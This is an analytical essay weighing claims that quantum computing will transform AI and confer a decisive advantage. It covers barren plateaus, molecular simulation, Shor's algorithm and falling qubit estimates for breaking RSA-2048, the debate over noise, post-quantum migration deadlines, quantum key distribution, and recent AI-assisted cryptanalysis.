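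Larger quantum models are also hard to train. As researchers add qubits, they can run into a barren plateau, where the error is almost the same for nearly all settings and training has no visible slope to follow. Measurement results are random, so detecting a slope of one part in a thousand takes about a million repetitions, and the slope can shrink exponentially with the number of qubits. Simpler circuits can avoid the problem, but *Benchmarking Quantum and Classical Machine Learning Models on Oncological Data* (2026) notes that they offer less potential for a quantum advantage.

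Gince, Sarkar and Kourtis (2026), in *A fermionic framework for quantum machine learning benchmarks*, tested this trade-off by replacing quantum circuits with similar ones that ordinary computers can simulate efficiently. Their best replacement tied with a general quantum circuit in 28 of 31 tests, so the general circuit gained little or nothing from being harder to simulate. The tests were small, and the researchers consider the benefit for real-world data unresolved. *Quantum vs. Classical Machine Learning* (2026) also reports that the quantum models in its comparison did not yet beat ordinary ones.

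### Molecular simulation

Herman's argument is much stronger for molecular simulation. Electrons in a molecule obey quantum mechanics, and the number of amplitudes needed to describe them exactly grows exponentially with the size of the molecule. A quantum computer can represent those amplitudes directly. Molecular simulation also avoids most of the loading problem, because the input is a short list of atoms and their positions, and the output may be a single number, such as the molecule's energy. Hoefler and colleagues consider chemistry and materials science the most promising applications of quantum computers.

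Researchers at American government laboratories agree. In *Blueprint for DOE Quantum Supercomputing*, Bennink, Blume-Kohout and colleagues (2026) expect the first scientific uses of quantum computers to be in materials science, chemistry, and nuclear and particle physics. They write that a quantum computer might need more than 1,000 logical qubits and billions of difficult operations to outperform the best supercomputers, though better algorithms could reduce this to about 100 logical qubits and hundreds of thousands of operations.

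Simulation methods for ordinary computers are improving too. Chemists have long used the FeMo-cofactor, part of the enzyme that bacteria use to turn nitrogen into ammonia, as an example of a molecule that would take a quantum computer to simulate. *Classical computational simulation of the FeMo-cofactor model to chemical accuracy* (2026) describes a simulation of its standard model on ordinary computers. Larger or more complicated molecules may still be too hard for these computers, but chemists cannot assume a problem needs a quantum computer just because it is hard today.

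Simulation could also help AI by producing training data. Chemists already train AI models on the calculated properties of some molecules to predict those of others much faster than a full calculation could. Spiropulu and Neven point out that these predictions can only be as accurate as the training data, which is poor for molecules whose electrons interact strongly. A quantum computer could calculate these molecules' properties more accurately, and an ordinary computer could then train the model on the results.

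The supply of examples might be small at first. Bennink and colleagues expect quantum computers to perform fewer than 100,000 logical operations per second. Even at that rate, a simulation that needs a billion sequential operations would take nearly three hours, and one machine could complete about 3,000 a year. That might be enough to correct an existing chemistry model, but it is tiny compared with the datasets used to train large language models.

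### The case for "Quantum AI"

Spiropulu, a physicist at the California Institute of Technology, and Neven, who leads Google's quantum laboratory, are more optimistic than most of the researchers above. They predict that AI will have become "Quantum AI" by the time it is a hundred years old, in the 2050s. One reason is that a quantum computer could train some neural networks exponentially faster if it had quantum memory, a device that supplies stored data as amplitudes. For *n* training examples and *t* passes through them, they estimate that the effort is proportional to *t* × *n*² for ordinary training and *n* + *t* × log *n* for quantum training. With a trillion examples and one pass, these formulas give 10²⁴ for ordinary training and about 10¹² for quantum training.

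They acknowledge that nobody knows how to build a large, fault-tolerant quantum memory at a reasonable cost. Zhao, Zlokapa and colleagues (2026) add in *Exponential quantum advantage in processing massive classical data* that the ordinary processors needed to run such a memory could often solve the problem themselves. Neven also co-wrote that paper.

Zhao and colleagues found a way to avoid the need for quantum memory. In their method, a quantum computer processes one piece of data at a time, slightly rotates the state of its qubits, and discards the data. After enough examples, the rotations add up to a usable substitute for the whole dataset. They proved that a small quantum computer can use this method to classify data, find its main pattern or solve linear equations, and that an ordinary computer would in general need exponentially more memory to do the same job. The proof does not depend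 on any unproved assumption about which problems are hard.

This is a real learning advantage, but it lies in memory. Zhao and colleagues say that an ordinary computer with enough memory may well be faster. Using simulations on ordinary computers, they estimated that fewer than 60 logical qubits could replace up to a million times as many stored numbers for film reviews and genetic data. Even 60 million numbers take up only a few hundred megabytes, which fits easily on a phone. The method would matter more for streams of data too large for anyone to store, such as those from particle colliders.

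Quantum computers have a clearer advantage when the data is quantum. Spiropulu and Neven describe a 2022 experiment by Google and several universities, in which a quantum processor learned about quantum states from exponentially fewer examples than ordinary methods need. To use this method outside the laboratory, engineers would have to connect quantum sensors to the processor without destroying the states on the way. Most of the data that AI learns from today, including text and photographs, is not quantum.

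### AI that helps build quantum computers

Herman also says in his hedgehog essay that AI can help engineers deal with noise, and he is right about this. Error correction relies on a program called a decoder, which uses disagreements between qubits to work out what went wrong. Google trained a neural network called AlphaQubit to do this, first on simulated errors and then on data from its Sycamore processor. Google DeepMind reported in 2024 that AlphaQubit made 6% fewer errors than the most accurate existing method, which was very slow, and 30% fewer than a leading fast one. That version of AlphaQubit was also too slow to correct errors in a superconducting quantum computer while it was running.

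Spiropulu and Neven describe further uses of AI in designing, inspecting and tuning chips. So AI already helps quantum computing, while most of the help quantum computing could give AI is still theoretical.

### Does Herman's division of AI still work?

Herman expected quantum computing to add little to generative AI and an almost unlimited amount to AI in industry. But scientists were already using generative AI to design proteins when he wrote in 2024. *De novo design of protein structure and function with RFdiffusion* (Watson, Juergens and colleagues, 2023) described a model that, much like an image generator, starts from random noise and refines it step by step into the shape of a new protein. In laboratory tests, some of the designs attached to their targets. Researchers usually combine RFdiffusion with two other AI models. ProteinMPNN supplies a sequence of amino acids that should fold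 into the shape, and AlphaFold, which predicts how proteins fold, helps filter the candidates.

Herman counts new drugs among the main benefits of convergence. Designing proteins is an early step in developing many drugs, and generative AI is now one of the tools for it, so if quantum computing can do little for generative AI, it can do little for that tool. But generative models will be among the tools that improve most if quantum computing can help a great deal with drug design, for example by supplying more accurate data on how molecules attract each other.

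Optimisation, another of Herman's four tasks, overlaps with generative AI in the same way. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve uses large language models to write and refine programs for optimisation problems, and Spiropulu and Neven suggest it could also discover efficient quantum circuits.

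## Would the first country with a large quantum computer gain a decisive advantage?

A large enough quantum computer could break much of the encryption in use today, whatever its effect on AI. In his essay on a quantum czar, Herman compares such a machine to nuclear weapons in the twentieth century. The comparison holds only if someone builds the machine while important secrets still depend on today's encryption.

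### What the machine could do

Shor's algorithm recovers the two secret primes behind an RSA key by finding the length of a repeating pattern. The number 21 is small enough to show the steps:

1. Take a smaller number, such as 2, and divide its successive powers by 21. The remainders are 2, 4, 8, 16, 11 and 1, and then they repeat. The pattern has a length of 6.
2. Raise 2 to half that length, which gives 8. The numbers on either side of 8 are 7 and 9.
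3. Find the largest number that divides both 7 and 21, and the largest that divides both 9 and 21. These are 7 and 3, the two primes.

Some starting numbers fail, and the programmer then tries another. An ordinary computer can do the second and third steps quickly even for huge numbers. But in RSA-2048, a common form of RSA whose public number is 2,048 bits long, the pattern is far too long to find by listing remainders. A quantum computer calculates the remainders for a superposition of many powers, then uses interference to make measurement results that reveal the pattern's length more likely. *Building Shor's Algorithm in Lean* (2026) describes how AI agents wrote the attack in a form that a proof checker can verify, so there is little doubt about the mathematics. A related version of the attack breaks elliptic-curve encryption, which protects many web connections.

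The owner of a large quantum computer could work out a private key from the public one, and then impersonate a bank's website or sign a fake software update. According to Mind Matters' *The Great Race for Military AI and Quantum Computing Is On*, Herman warned in 2021 that such an attack would be stealthy because the attacker could pose as a legitimate user. He is right, since a signature made with a stolen key looks genuine.

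The owner could also read old messages. In the NSA's *Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2023), American agencies warned that spies could target sensitive information now and decrypt it with a quantum computer later. A message sent today that must stay secret until 2046 is at risk if anyone builds such a computer before then.

### Herman's 2021 forecast

Herman gave that warning at the COSM technology conference, where he also made his most specific forecast. Mind Matters reports that he expected code-breaking to require 3,000 to 4,000 qubits, said the best machines had about 130, and predicted that quantum computers would be powerful enough in five to ten years, or between late 2026 and 2031. The article adds that China held the record for qubits, which is doubtful because the American company IBM announced a 127-qubit chip that autumn.

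Herman's 3,000 to 4,000 is a reasonable number of logical qubits. A well-known circuit for Shor's algorithm needs two for each bit of the number being factored, plus three more, which makes 4,099 for RSA-2048. Some newer circuits need fewer, and the one in *Heterogeneous architectures enable a 138x reduction in physical qubit requirements* (2026) uses 1,399. But the 130 qubits in existing machines were physical ones. The leading estimate in 2021 was 20 million physical qubits, which is about 150,000 times as many as those machines had, rather than the 30 times suggested by comparing 4,000 with 130.

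Researchers have since greatly reduced that estimate. Craig Gidney of Google, who had calculated the 20 million with Martin Ekerå, brought it below one million in 2025, as *Reducing RSA-2048 Factoring Resources Below One Billion Toffolis* (2026) recounts. He found ways to store idle qubits more densely and to prepare the most demanding operations with fewer resources. *The Pinnacle Architecture* (2026) describes a machine with fewer than 100,000 physical qubits, and *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits* (Londe, 2026) describes one that needs only about 23,000 qubits of a special superconducting type.

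| Estimate | Physical qubits | Time to break one RSA-2048 key |
|---|---|---|
| Gidney and Ekerå, 2021 | 20 million | 8 hours |
| Gidney, 2025 | Under 1 million | About 5 days |
| Pinnacle, 2026 (smallest version) | Under 100,000 | 1 month |
| Pinnacle, 2026 (larger version) | 1 million | 8 hours |
| Londe, 2026 | About 23,000 | 3.14 days |

The smaller machines would be harder to build in other ways. Gidney's design uses a flat grid in which each qubit connects to four neighbours. *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (2026) points out that Pinnacle's qubits would each need ten connections, and that nobody has an efficient decoder for its error-correcting codes. Londe's cat qubits suppress one of the two main kinds of error, in which a 0 flips to a 1 or the reverse. The figure of 23,000 qubits assumes that such flips almost never happen. If each qubit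 flips about once an hour, the machine needs 45,000. Even Gidney's estimate makes no allowance for qubits on the grid that don't work, according to *Qubit Yield Is Missing From Headline CRQC Estimates* (Ivezic, 2026).

Real machines are still far smaller. Google's Willow chip, announced in 2024, and China's Zuchongzhi 3.0, announced in 2025, each have 105 physical qubits. Gidney's design would need nearly 10,000 times as many. The early end of Herman's forecast has arrived, and nobody has publicly shown a machine that can break real keys. The late end, 2031, is more plausible than it was when he spoke, mainly because the attack now needs fewer qubits. The White House wants a fault-tolerant computer for scientific research by 2028, but that computer could be much smaller than one that can break codes.

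### The argument about noise

A few scientists think nobody will ever build a large quantum computer. Herman attacked them in his 2022 Forbes column, naming Gil Kalai of the Hebrew University and Mikhail Dyakonov of the University of Montpellier. He called both physicists, though Kalai is a mathematician.

Kalai objects that small, noisy quantum computers are too weak to produce the high-quality error-correcting states that larger ones need. Engineers would have to reduce noise below a certain level before error correction could help, and he believes this is physically impossible. He also expects errors in entangled qubits to come in correlated bursts, which are especially hard to correct.

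Dyakonov argues that nobody could control the amplitudes of a thousand qubits, because there are about 10³⁰⁰ of these continuously varying quantities, more than there are particles in the visible universe. Most quantum engineers would answer that they don't need to control each amplitude. They control operations on one or two qubits at a time, and the checks used in error correction turn small continuous errors into a limited set of definite ones.

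Herman replied that quantum computers kept getting bigger and better, and that governments and large companies were still investing. That investment shows only that investors are hopeful. He also argued that IonQ's charged atoms can reduce noise, and that ordinary computers make quantum ones practical by reading out and interpreting their results. The point about charged atoms does address the objection. With an error rate typical of charged atoms, Pinnacle would need as few as 53,000 qubits. But these qubits are slow, and even a million of them would take almost three months to break one key. His point about ordinary computers is weaker, because interpreting a result does not remove the errors in it.

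Herman also treated the sceptics and Scorpion Capital, the short seller that had attacked IonQ, as parts of the same campaign. Scorpion quoted the sceptics, but its accusations were about one company. Whether IonQ exaggerated its progress is a separate question from whether large quantum computers are possible. Herman wrote that he had visited IonQ's computer and seen it working. That is evidence against a literal hoax, though it is weak evidence about whether the company deserved its share price.

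The best evidence against Kalai came in 2024, when Google's researchers reported storing one logical qubit on Willow in grids of three sizes. The error rate fell by about half each time they enlarged the grid. This should happen once noise is below the critical level, which Kalai had doubted anyone could reach. A Chinese team reported a similar but smaller improvement on a 107-qubit chip in 2025.

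These experiments do not settle the dispute, because storing a qubit is easier than calculating with a thousand of them. At Google's rate of improvement, a logical qubit that fails once in a million cycles would need 1,457 physical qubits. Gidney's attack would run for hundreds of billions of cycles, so it would need a much lower failure rate. In a related test, Google's team also found correlated bursts of errors about once an hour. At that rate, about 120 bursts would occur during a five-day calculation.

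Other critics accept the physics but doubt the timetable. In *Quantum computing has a hype problem*, Das Sarma (2022), a physicist with more than 100 papers on the subject, called quantum computing one of the most important developments in science. He expected an attack on RSA to need millions or even billions of physical qubits, an estimate that now looks too high. But he said that nobody knows when a useful machine will arrive, and he was baffled by promises of early profits. He doubted that small quantum computers would do much for drug design, because calculating molecular structure is a tiny part of developing a drug. Herman's column does not address this more moderate criticism.

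### How new encryption reduces the prize

The targets of a code-breaking computer, unlike those of a nuclear weapon, can mostly protect themselves by changing their software. Herman himself told his audience at COSM "Don't panic", because the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) was choosing encryption methods that quantum computers could not break. NIST published its first standards in August 2024, four months before he called such a computer decisive.

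The American government has now set deadlines for using quantum-resistant algorithms. An order that President Trump signed in June 2026 requires the most important systems to change how they agree on encryption keys by 2030 and how they sign data by 2031 (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). Agencies have until 2035 to finish the rest. It makes sense to change key agreement first, since spies can already record messages and decrypt them once they have a quantum computer. They cannot use one to forge signatures until then.

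If the United States meets these deadlines and the machine arrives in the 2030s, its owner will be able to read few important new American messages. The owner could still decrypt old recordings and attack organisations that had not updated their encryption. Herman argues in his column that the power grid and the financial system would suffer heavily if they were not ready, a much better argument than the comparison with nuclear weapons. Similarly, Giordano (2026) of the US National Defense University, in *Quantum Technologies, Part Two*, considers slow adoption of the new encryption perhaps the main quantum risk of the next five to fifteen years.

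The owner would also have to choose targets carefully. At 3.14 days per key, Londe's machine could break about 116 RSA-2048 keys a year. It would take up to an hour to break a 256-bit elliptic-curve key, which works out to a little under 9,000 a year. Many web connections create a fresh key for each session, so the owner would have to attack recordings one by one. That could be well worth the effort for a diplomat's messages, but it would not decrypt everyone's communications at once. A key that signs software updates would be more valuable, because a single forgery could affect every computer that relies on that key.

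### Herman's case for quantum key distribution

Herman thinks post-quantum cryptography is not enough on its own and wants the government to use quantum key distribution alongside it. In his czar essay, he accuses the National Security Agency (NSA) of doing the country "a disservice" by discouraging interest in quantum key distribution. The idea of using both is sensible, because someone may find an easy way to solve the mathematical problems behind post-quantum cryptography, while quantum key distribution relies on physics.

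The NSA has published several objections to quantum key distribution. It does not prove who is at the other end of the line, so users still need another method for that. It requires special equipment and cannot be added to a network as software. Long links usually need relay stations that handle the keys, and anyone who controls a station can steal them. Real devices may also be less secure than they are in theory. Because eavesdropping disrupts the signal, an attacker can shut down a link by tampering with it.

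Recent research supports Herman's worry about relying on one kind of mathematics. In November 2026 Anthropic published a new quantum attack on lattice problems, which are the basis of several of NIST's standards. Outside cryptographers reviewed it in CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) and found that even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations would be far too few to break the standards this way, but they expected improvements. They recommended continuing the move to post-quantum cryptography, combining methods with different mathematical foundations, and standardising more of them. This costs less than quantum key distribution and doesn't need its special equipment.

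### Chinese military thinking

China has invested more than the United States in quantum communication, partly for defensive reasons. In *Is China seeking “quantum surprise?”*, Kania (2018) traced much of the effort to Edward Snowden's 2013 leaks, which revealed how exposed China was to American spying. She wrote that Beijing could gain an intelligence advantage if it moved its most sensitive messages to quantum networks. An American quantum computer could then decrypt fewer Chinese messages. But Kania doubted that the networks would be unhackable in practice, because the people who build and use them make mistakes.

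Kania also considered what AI and quantum computing might do together, six years before Herman's convergence essay. China's national AI plan made quantum-accelerated machine learning a priority, and Chinese researchers had tested a data-analysis algorithm on a six-photon processor. She thought the combination might speed up progress in AI but called the idea speculative. She saw a more direct military use for quantum radar, which might detect American stealth aircraft, but she could not verify the Chinese reports about it. She wrote that the Chinese military hoped to "leapfrog" the United States in fields where the Americans had no secure lead. She advised Washington to take that ambition seriously and to examine each claimed advance critically.

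Giordano's more recent assessment is also cautious. He says quantum computers are not ready for immediate military use and expects quantum sensors to matter first, for example where an enemy is jamming GPS. He thinks large fault-tolerant machines might change weapons design, intelligence work and the balance between major powers in 16 to 30 years, especially if only some countries had them. Herman predicts something similar, but much sooner and with more certainty. Moir (2019) makes a different objection in *AI and Quantum Supremacy Will Not Defeat Revolutionary Warfare*, arguing that no lead in computing can make up for abandoning allies, as he thought the United States had just done in Syria.

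### AI as a code-breaker

AI has started to weaken encryption without a quantum computer. In November 2026, Google DeepMind's AI agents, working with human cryptographers, found more efficient ways to forge signatures made with 1024-bit RSA keys and to factor the keys themselves. Some systems still use these older keys. According to *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* (Kovacs, 2026), keys of 2,048 bits or more remain secure against these methods. The result supports Herman's belief that AI will matter to national security, but it is not an example of convergence.

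*Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele, 2026) reports that Stephen Weis set a record in September by factoring RSA-896, an 896-bit challenge number, in ten days. He used Anthropic's Claude to adapt factoring software for graphics chips. By the usual formula for the best published method, RSA-2048 would be tens of billions of times harder to factor.

There are better examples of AI and quantum computing working together. Anthropic's lattice attack is an algorithm for a quantum computer, and *Reducing RSA-2048 Factoring Resources Below One Billion Toffolis* describes using language models to design circuits for Shor's algorithm that need fewer Toffoli gates, a basic operation that takes a lot of resources to run reliably. The 2021 design needed 2.7 billion of these gates, and the new circuits need fewer than one billion. In both cases AI makes a future quantum attack easier to plan, but neither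 involves a quantum computer improving AI.

A more serious discovery may already have been made. In the *Joint Statement from ONCD, NSA, and CISA on Recent Advances* of 2 December 2026, the White House cyber office and two security agencies said AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some encryption now in use. They saw no immediate and widespread threat. Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) confirmed three days later that they had separately found mathematical weaknesses while testing unreleased models. They said NIST's post-quantum standards were unaffected, and they moved up the replacement of their own encryption to the first half of 2027.

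Neither the companies nor the government has said which methods are weak. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) collects unconfirmed reports. The cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda inferred from the NSA's advice that the discovery might be a way to attack 256-bit elliptic curves with ordinary computers. The security expert Bruce Schneier said a reliable source had told him that one widely used curve was "broken", but noted that cryptographers use the word differently from most people. Rob Joyce, formerly of the NSA, thought people were reading too much into the warnings. If Valsorda is right and the attack becomes practical, a country could gain part of the advantage Herman describes by leading in AI, before anyone builds a large quantum computer.
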